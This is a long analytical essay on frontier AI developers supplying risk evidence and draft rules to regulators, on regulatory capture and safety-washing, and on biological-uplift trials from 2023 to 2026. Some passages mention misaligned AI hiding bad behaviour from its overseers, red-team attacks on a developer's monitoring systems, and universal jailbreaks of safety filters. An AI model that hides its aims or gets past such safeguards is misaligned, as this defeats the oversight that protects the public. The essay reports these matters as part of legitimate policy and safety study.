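# Frontier AI developers as suppliers of risk evidence and standards to regulators

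## Why a leading AI developer would bring evidence and rules to government

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have also supplied much of what governments know about the dangers of those models, and a good part of the rules. They report what their models can do and write safety policies that legislators later borrow from. Some campaign for laws that would bind their competitors too. Supporters say cautious companies are using their position to get the whole industry regulated, while critics say the industry is steering its own regulation (regulatory capture) or passing off ordinary conduct as safety work (safety-washing).

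AI developers can supply governments with risk evidence, draft standards and political backing, and a company can be reliable about one while using another to serve itself. Risk evidence is information about what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Anthropic, for example, disclosed a large increase in the hacking ability of its Mythos model while the model was still unreleased. A draft standard is an early version of a rule. One example is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks from frontier developers. Political backing is open support for a binding law, as when Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly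 before the legislature passed it.

### What developers know and governments do not

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, lists information that developers have and outsiders usually lack: what data a model was trained on, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. Access to the training data matters because filtering it can keep a model from learning about biological threats, and an official who cannot see the data cannot tell whether the developer filtered it.

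The gap between what a developer knows and what government knows is widest for models that the company has not released or uses only internally. Developers increasingly use their strongest models inside the company for AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that an outsider would want answered, such as how much of the company's computing power goes to internal models, whether the models work for minutes or days without human steering, and what share of changes to the training code a human expert reviews. California's SB 53 already requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks for a description of how a model has been used, but neither specifies which facts about these deployments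 a developer must give. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes the worst case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know that it exists.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something gravely harmful, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. It can be a set of questions or a study, which costs more, in which some people do a task with the model's help and others do it without. Researchers call the difference in their results uplift. Both kinds of test depend on how hard the tester tried. A poorly written prompt, or a model that refuses to answer, can make a dangerous system look harmless, and the developer knows better than anyone how much effort went into the test. Methods are still unsettled,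 and NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift.

Even an honest and competent tester may not know what a result means. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

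Governments also depend on developers to learn what safeguards cost. A legislator considering whether to require a safeguard wants to know if it would cripple the business, and often the only people who have run it at scale work for the company. Anthropic reports that it put its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in place at "reasonable costs". It is much less hopeful about the next levels up, citing a finding by RAND, a research institute, that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Both statements may well be true, but they would also suit a company that wanted regulators to require the existing safeguards and not the harder ones.

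Outsiders can check some of this. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices. One of the best known is METR, a non-profit in California. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR, with Anthropic's agreement, spent three weeks attacking parts of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Two government bodies do similar work, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave them non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The government testers found ways to get past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

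CAISI, the body US officials can turn to for a second opinion on a developer's claims, is less settled than that role suggests. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which resulted from a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Secretary re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By May 2026, its national-security testing taskforce included more than ten agencies, according to NIST, and new agreements with developers that month allowed it to evaluate models before their public release. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of the events of 2025 and 2026 happened while it was still CAISI. An Associated Press story, published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a tiny division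 with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The version in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### The deployment problem

In essays published in 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave reasons why a leading AI developer would bring evidence and rules to government. He assumed that companies might soon build AI able to automate most of what people do to advance science and technology. Such systems could be misaligned, meaning that they have dangerous aims of their own. Misalignment could be hard to detect, because training a system out of bad behaviour may only teach it to hide that behaviour until humans can no longer stop it.

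A company on the verge of building such a system faces what Karnofsky called the deployment problem. It may cause the catastrophe itself if it rushes, but someone less careful may get there first if it holds back. He compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine would kill all the runners, so one runner's caution is not enough to keep that runner safe.

A cautious developer therefore has work to do beyond making its own systems safe. Karnofsky illustrated this with an imaginary company, Magma, and an imaginary international agency that tracks dangerous projects. Until somebody has AI that is very powerful and reliably safe, Magma should guard its models against theft and look for deals with rivals that would ease the race. It should also produce what he called public goods, such as evidence on whether misaligned AI is a real danger and on which remedies work.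 Magma would have to create some of that evidence on purpose, for instance by training a system to misbehave under controlled conditions, because watching AI in ordinary use might reveal nothing until it was too late.

Karnofsky also sketched how evidence could turn into binding rules. Researchers develop tests for dangerous AI, and the leading companies promise not to build or release a system that such a test shows to be dangerous. Newer companies make the same promise, because refusing would put off employees and investors. Governments then write the promise into regulation and eventually into treaties, and watch for violators, especially projects that use enormous computing power and have volunteered nothing about their safety practices. If a disaster looked imminent, he thought, governments might have to shut such projects down, in extreme cases by cyberattack or the threat of military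 force.

Karnofsky is not a neutral party. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He began working full-time at Anthropic in January 2025. His 2022 argument also assumes that Magma and the agency are good actors who trust each other, which he called relatively rosy. That simplification is fair for working out what a well-meaning company should do, but it doesn't help a government decide whether a particular company is well-meaning.

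Anthropic built much the same reasoning into its scaling policy, an idea that Karnofsky had helped METR develop. Anthropic explains that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would first apply the matching safeguards to itself, then take the evidence to other companies and governments and urge them to do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued along related lines in his policy essays.

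The main reason to let companies draft the standards is speed. A company can publish a rough policy, find its flaws and publish a better one, whereas every change to a statute means a new political fight. Karnofsky therefore suggested that legislators might require companies to publish risk practices with certain broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. Lawmakers went on to do something close to this. Transparency laws, the most common kind so far, require developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results and to report incidents, but don't set a minimum level of safety. The drawback is that the state starts from the company's own list of which dangers count.

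### Four premises

Put in order, the case for a cautious developer acting this way rests on four claims:

1. The developer sees the danger before anyone else does, and reports it.
2. Governments believe the report and act on it.
3. The rules that follow bind careless developers as well as careful ones.
4. The good that the rules do outweighs the harm of speeding up the race.

The argument depends on all of these conditions. For example, rules that bind only careful developers would let the people Karnofsky was worried about take the lead.

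A developer is well placed to see a danger early, for the reasons above, but the case for relying on it to report the danger is weaker. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a finding that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, relays the company's admission that this gave it an incentive not to declare such a finding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) loosens the link between findings and consequences by separating the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own safety roadmap and periodic risk reports. Anthropic therefore has less to lose by reporting a danger, but its reports also trigger less action. The warnings about biological weapons that developers have issued since 2023 are the longest-running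 test of whether they see a danger early and describe it accurately.

Governments may not be persuaded by the evidence a developer brings them. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that safety had yet to gain traction in Washington. Thresholds that had seemed clear on paper had proved ambiguous in practice, and Anthropic conceded that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for industry-wide action. Within three months, Axios was describing a White House pivot toward safety, and the cybersecurity demonstrations of 2026 were probably the reason. Persuading a government also carries a risk. Karnofsky worried that a government convinced of what AI can do might decide that it should deploy the most advanced systems before its rivals did.

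Which developers the rules bind depends on how they are drafted. Many bills set a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as 10^26, above which the rules apply. A common rule of thumb estimates a model's training operations as six times its parameters (its adjustable values) times the word fragments it learns from, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion fragments is almost exactly at the threshold. A compute threshold is appealing because developers can work out their figure before training starts and small firms fall well below it. However, compute measures size, which is only a stand-in for danger. A threshold in Californian law also has no effect on a developer in China that offers no service in California.

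A federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. States may still set stricter rules if the federal law sets a minimum standard, but not if it sets a maximum. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers one such proposal, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The fights over SB 1047 in California, the later state laws and Anthropic's own federal bill are all partly about who would have to comply. So is the campaign for chip export controls, which targets developers whom American safety laws can't reach.

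The last premise is the hardest to test. A developer has to be near the frontier to have anything worth reporting, but being there pushes its competitors to move faster. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and less responsible companies could take the lead. That may be true, but the same argument could justify almost any pace as long as some rival seemed less responsible.

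Disclosure also has risks. Karnofsky recognised in 2022 that news of an impressive capability could spur incautious developers to race harder, and Charnock and colleagues see the same risk if a company reveals that it is moving computing power from customers to internal research. They propose publishing summaries and giving the details in confidence to regulators and trusted outside parties. This probably reduces the pressure to race, but it leaves the public, and any critic who suspects the company's motives, with only the summaries.

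The developer's influence on government makes up for these harms only to the extent that it changed the outcome. If a legislature would have passed the same law without the company's evidence, that evidence did nothing to offset the faster AI development. The effect is hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had stayed out of the race, and legislators seldom record what changed their minds.

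## How to tell useful information from regulatory capture and safety-washing

When an AI company supplies governments with evidence and draft rules, critics often accuse it of regulatory capture or safety-washing. Both charges are more serious than lobbying, which means trying to persuade officials. Lobbying is legal and sometimes improves a rule, as when a company points out a real mistake in a draft. To prove capture, a critic has to show that the rule got worse for the public, and to prove safety-washing, that the safety work did much less than the company led people to think.

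### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation*, George Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can do things that no company can, such as shutting newcomers out of a market, and Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use the state to do this. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Railways used the law against trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains.

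Later economists added less direct kinds of influence. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews work on officials who move between agencies and industry, on threats, and on informational lobbying, in which a company sways a decision through what it tells the regulator. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* credits Dal Bó with defining capture as a process by which firms influence and manipulate the authorities meant to supervise them. Read loosely, that definition might include a company that changed a regulator's mind with an accurate test result.

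Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher bar. They reserve the word for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore do three things:

1. Say what would serve the public interest, in terms specific enough that someone else could show them to be wrong.
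2. Show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the move and worked for it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An industry's support for a rule isn't enough to show regulatory capture. A careful food company may welcome inspections because a careless competitor could frighten away everyone's customers. Stigler proposed inferring a rule's purpose from who gained by it, but Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners nearly always finds some.

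Yew and Judge (2025) recount in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and that the final Act exempts most of it. To prove capture, a critic would also have to show that the exemption harms the public and that Google's request helped bring it about, since others may have wanted the same exemption.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should, and strong if the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new system. Weak capture is a reason to repair a law, and they complain that people who find any capture tend to call for repeal right away.

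This test is hard to apply to AI. Carpenter suggests in an article for ProMarket that a statute's purpose could serve as the measure of the public interest. That works for an agency applying an existing law, but many disputes about AI concern bills that legislators are still writing. A critic can compare the first draft of a bill with its final text, but the first draft may have been bad.

Intent is even harder to establish. A developer that sincerely believed its proposal would protect the public would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, even if the proposal mostly protected the developer. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases because they think false diagnoses are currently far more common. Outsiders can rarely see what a company intends, but they can often work out who would pay for the rule it supports.

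### Who pays for a safety rule

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which leaves established AI companies as the bootleggers. The comparison explains why an AI safety law might pass, but it doesn't settle whether the law is good, because the Baptists could have been right about alcohol even though bootleggers gained from the bans.

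A company can profit from a rule that costs it money. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. If a rule makes production more expensive for a company's competitors, they will sell less or charge more, and the market price will go up. The company gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does.

Equal compliance costs can have this effect. Suppose the staff, audits and paperwork for a new safety law cost $20 million a year for any company that trains a frontier model. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 4%. The larger company could support the law at very little cost relative to its revenue.

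Regulation in other industries has favored large firms over small ones. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that large drug companies can handle the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 also led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman argues that rules can favor large firms even when they improve health or safety on balance.

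If the law in the example exempted companies with revenue below $1 billion, the $500 million company would pay nothing, and the largest developer would be supporting a law that imposed costs on itself but not on this rival. However, a developer with $2 billion would still pay 1% of its revenue, 25 times the largest company's share, and one that had just grown past the threshold would owe about 2%. The exemption could also weaken the law, because a start-up with rich investors might train a dangerous model while earning almost nothing.

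Legislators may add such an exemption whatever the largest companies want. Stigler observed that small firms tend to have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%.

The cost of a rule also depends on what each company already does. A developer that already publishes a safety framework will spend little to comply with a law that requires one, especially if legislators borrowed its format, while a competitor may have to hire a team. This gives the first developer a real advantage, but the cause could equally be capture or a legislature copying good practice. Carpenter and Moss criticize economists who found that workplace-safety and environmental rules fell hardest on small firms and Southern industries, and took this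 as proof that those firms' competitors had used regulation against them. Such a pattern is only a reason to look for evidence of capture.

### Safety-washing

Safety-washing, a word modelled on greenwashing, usually means presenting conduct as safety work when it does little for safety, to gain trust or ward off stricter rules. *Safetywashing* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a more technical sense, for passing off improvements in a model's general abilities as improvements in safety. The paper compares dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, and finds that on many of the safety benchmarks the more capable models simply did better. A developer could therefore raise its safety score by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Anyone with the scores can check for this kind of safety-washing without guessing at the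 company's motives.

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards after government testers got past them. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, is therefore too sweeping in arguing that testing frontier models would do nothing for real safety and that companies would find ways to protect their profits from the results.

Yew and Judge describe a subtler problem, in which useful safety work also helps companies avoid regulation. Companies say their evaluations are rigorous enough to support the voluntary commitments in their safety frameworks, but they also argue that the science of evaluation is too young for detailed laws. Governments and universities then work to improve the science, often with the companies' money or cooperation, which makes the voluntary commitments look more respectable while binding rules are delayed. Yew and Judge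 call this regulatory backburning, after the practice of fighting a wildfire with a smaller, controlled one.

They are also suspicious of policies that seem to require no sacrifice from a company. When Anthropic introduced its scaling policy in 2023, it assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of its Claude models or make the models less available. Yew and Judge compare outside evaluators to credit-rating agencies, which had an incentive to give good ratings to the bonds of the banks that hired them.

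Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations are useless or that companies are necessarily insincere. Companies' two claims about evaluations can both be true, since a test may be good enough to justify a precaution but too crude to write into a statute. A policy that changed nothing in 2023 might also have been reasonable if that year's models were not yet dangerous. Such a policy is tested when a model crosses a threshold and the promised safeguard is expensive. Companies that campaign for binding laws fit the argument less well, unless the laws only require what those companies already do.

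### When to believe an interested party

A claim can be true even if the company that makes it would profit from being believed. A regulator needs to know how much more likely the company is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a regulator thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. Its developer raises the alarm 90% of the time when a model is dangerous, but also 60% of the time when a model is safe, perhaps because alarms bring publicity or build support for rules that would hurt its rivals. Out of 100 dangerous models and 100 safe ones, the developer would raise 90 true alarms and 60 false ones. An alarm would be right 90 times out of 150, so hearing one should raise the regulator's estimate only from 50% to 60%.

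Suppose that outside checking cuts the false alarms to 10%. The developer would then raise 90 true alarms and 10 false ones, so an alarm should raise the regulator's estimate of the chance of danger to 90%. The company may be just as self-interested, but it can no longer get away with exaggerating. Its silence also becomes more reassuring. If the developer raised no alarm, the regulator should put the chance of danger at 10%, compared with 20% without the checking.

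Real regulators don't know these percentages, but they can check whether the company's earlier warnings proved right and whether it loses anything by issuing the new one. A warning that leads a company to hold back its own product is usually more believable than one that leads only to rules for others, although holding back a product can also be good publicity. The same reasoning applies when a developer says its model is safe. The developer is then tempted to miss real dangers, so the regulator needs to know how often the developer's tests would have caught one.

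Outside checks work only if auditors see the right model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, worried that a company could deceive its auditors by choosing which model to show them. His *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* proposed paying whistleblowers who expose such tricks, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. Writing before the 2024 US election, he thought that no pre-release model test had come close to showing that a developer posed no significant danger to others.

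Companies can also keep quiet about a bad result. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that this silence can count against them. Suppose every developer runs the same safety test, scores from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) are equally likely, and a developer can hide its score but not fake it. If everyone kept quiet, the regulator would assume that each had the average score, 2.5, so developers with a 4 would publish. The average among the rest would then be 2, so developers with a 3 would publish too, and then those with a 2 would do the same. Only developers with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and the regulator could safely assume that any silent developer scored 1.

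This stops working if the regulator doesn't know who ran the test. Suppose half the developers never ran it. Silence might then mean a bad score or no score. Developers with a 3 or a 4 would still publish, but those with a 1 or a 2 could hide among the untested. Even a regulator who reasoned perfectly would expect a silent developer to score about 2.2 on average, which is far too high for one that knows it scored 1.

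The second situation is closer to how AI companies work, since they do much of their testing in private and outsiders often can't tell which tests they ran. Even a law that set no passing score could help by requiring developers to announce their tests in advance or report every test they ran. Medical journals ask researchers to register clinical trials beforehand for much the same reason.

A company can hide bad news from a regulator by submitting too much information as well as by withholding it. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, used the term information capture for the influence that participants gain over an agency by overloading it with material. American law does little to filter what they submit, which gives them an incentive to send too much. Wagner added that rules meant to make decisions transparent have worsened the problem, until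 only the best-informed insiders can follow what an agency is doing. The term can also describe a company that controls what a regulator knows by withholding information. An AI developer could do both by submitting a safety report of several hundred pages that omits the most important test.

### Is AI especially prone to capture?

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that few authors have examined the problem in detail. Researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules for AI. Metcalf worries that powerful organisations could use those popular rules to enrich themselves unjustly.

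There are good reasons to worry about regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites the view that agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively, and so must rely on industry experts. A few large companies also have a lot to gain or lose from each rule, while the harm from a bad rule is spread so thinly across the public that hardly anyone will organise against it. Dickinson proposes writing very few new laws and relying on general ones, such as those on fraud and compensation for harm. That would leave less for companies to capture, but courts mostly deal with harm after it has happened, which is a serious drawback if the harm could be catastrophic.

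Regulators that stopped relying on companies would lose both information they need and developers' help with safety tasks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which only the developer of a frontier model could take primary responsibility, including checking the training data for security vulnerabilities, watching for illicit requests and giving the government models to test before release.

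It makes more sense to give regulators the means to check what developers tell them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which drew on 17 interviews with experts, recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding independent of the industry. This would take years and cost a lot of money, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for the same people.

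### Too heavy or too light

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often disagree about what the companies are trying to get. As the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people into supporting regulation that would hurt start-ups. On this view, capture makes rules too burdensome. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mainly feared that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* similarly complains that the US government let industry experts lead its approach to AI, and that much of the industry then fought even a narrow safety bill in California.

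A law could be both too heavy and too light if it required expensive paperwork from small companies and changed nothing important at large ones. Usually, though, a critic has to choose, because legislators should cut back a law that is too heavy, or exempt more companies from it, and strengthen one that is too light. The two sides also judge laws by different ideas of the public interest, which is why Carpenter and Moss want anyone alleging capture to state theirs. Broad definitions of capture hide this disagreement. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the Dublin research group AIAL, counted 249 instances fitting patterns of capture in 100 articles, but its definition covers any process that leads public bodies to act for corporations rather than people.

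### Five questions to ask of each case

Since a company's motives are so hard to establish, it is more useful to ask about things that leave some trace:

1. What did the developer supply? It may have been risk evidence, a draft standard or political backing.
2. Who could check it? An outsider needs access to the right model, a record of which tests the company ran, and the freedom to report a bad result.
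3. Whom would the rule bind, and at whose cost? The answer depends on the exemptions, on each company's size and on whether the developer already does what the rule would require.
4. How did law or government action change? A developer may have campaigned loudly for a rule that never passed, or quietly altered one that did.
5. Would it have changed anyway? Other supporters, similar laws elsewhere and alarming events at the time all make it less likely that the developer was decisive.

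## Warnings about biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could soon enable many more people to carry out a large-scale biological attack. He based the warning on a six-month study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). The study examined whether AI could supply the specialist knowledge that some steps in making a biological weapon require and that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued at the same pace, models without safeguards would fill in all of them within two to three years.

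He told the senators little about the study, described its findings only in broad terms, and offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one. He added that the officials and research institutes Anthropic had already briefed found the results disquieting. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, a post from the same month, reports that the experts spent more than 150 hours, or about four weeks of work for one person, testing a model without its usual monitoring. His testimony gave no figure for how often the model was right and didn't compare the model's help with what the same people could have found by searching online.

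That comparison matters because a model that only repeats public information adds little to the danger. Researchers at RAND and OpenAI published the first attempts at the comparison six months later.

### The first comparisons with the internet

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), reports an experiment in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Specialists in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The average score was 3.52 for teams with only the internet and 3.30 for teams with a model. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance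 about 64% of the time. The judges found none of the plans satisfactory.

The study could easily have missed a real effect, because it had so few teams that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. The best plan came from an extra team skilled at getting past a model's safeguards, but its score was due mostly to careful reading of published papers. One of the two models also refused many of the questions. Amodei had warned about what models could do without safeguards, so a test of models with safeguards only partly addressed his warning.

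OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, each working alone, on written tasks covering five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know who had used the model marked the answers out of 10. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for biologists with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with 100 participants only a very large effect would have been. The biologists with GPT-4 had a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, which may explain why they gained more than the students.

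RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both conclusions might be overstated, RAND's because its study had looked only at planning. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are more than three years old.

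### The stronger safeguards of 2025

Anthropic's own early trials were no more alarming. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people and basic procedures, in which those who had Claude did no better than the others. But everyone did surprisingly well, which made the company doubt that a lack of practical experience would stop a beginner. The company's *Strategic warning for AI risk* (March 2025) reports that novices with the newest model did somewhat better on weapons-related tasks than novices without it, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

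The gap between people with and without the model was much wider in the trial of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. People who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much, but all of them still made critical errors.

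Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 times or less acceptable and an uplift of 5 times or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but so close to its limit that the company felt it could not rule out the danger. It released the model with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model and filters that block a narrow class of dangerous biological information. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company acknowledged that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them.

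The trial was too small to place a model precisely between those lines. Anthropic reported both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If that is a margin of error, the control group's true average could have been as high as 38%, which would make the uplift about 1.7 times, or as low as 12%, which would make it more than 5 times. With the control group at 25%, a fivefold uplift would have required an impossible score of 125%, though Anthropic had an alternative trigger in raw points. Given this uncertainty, adding the safeguards was sensible. They required some extra computing and occasionally blocked legitimate requests, but the company could still sell the model.

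In July 2025, OpenAI similarly classified its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology under its own safety framework, a label for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI, too, called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so. Few companies were running trials that might have provided such evidence. In the same month, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a trial on human participants, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study the year before.

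### Novices in the laboratory

Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran the largest test so far of whether AI helps beginners do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Over eight weeks the participants worked on their own on tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

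Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

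Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which counts against a forecast that depended on safeguards working.

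One way to reconcile the two studies is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from working in a laboratory and that text can't easily convey. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), in which RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio reanalysed the Active Site trial, suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The reanalysis used participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting past an early planning step, of whom only 12 went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had started the laboratory work with a plan that could have succeeded. The other plans were often flawed because a model had given wrong advice. The success rate at the bench might therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice the original figure. Models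 from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

SecureBio has a professional interest here, since it builds biology tests that Anthropic and other developers use. But its explanation is easy to test by repeating the trial with current models. The effect should be larger if the explanation is correct.

### How the forecast looks now

Amodei's forecast of two to three years meant a date between July 2025 and July 2026. The Active Site trial took place at the start of that period, and the models clearly did not give beginners everything they lacked. The early end of the forecast was therefore wrong, at least for people with no training. The late end is harder to judge because the best laboratory evidence comes from models that are now about 18 months old.

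Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests and clearly beat human experts on them. Scores on those tests therefore no longer show which models are more worrying. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments are falsely reassuring when they assume that the need for tacit knowledge will stop an attacker. They cite a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemical work to build a bomb. Their view is a notable change from two years earlier, when RAND researchers found no measurable effect from AI models, but the paper is an argument by two authors, not a new trial.

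Beginners may also be the wrong group to focus on, because Amodei spoke of a wider range of actors, and someone with a biology degree is better placed to notice when a model is wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that the company found concerning, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). Amodei seems to have been right that the risk would grow, but he expected this somewhat too early.

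### The executive order of October 2023

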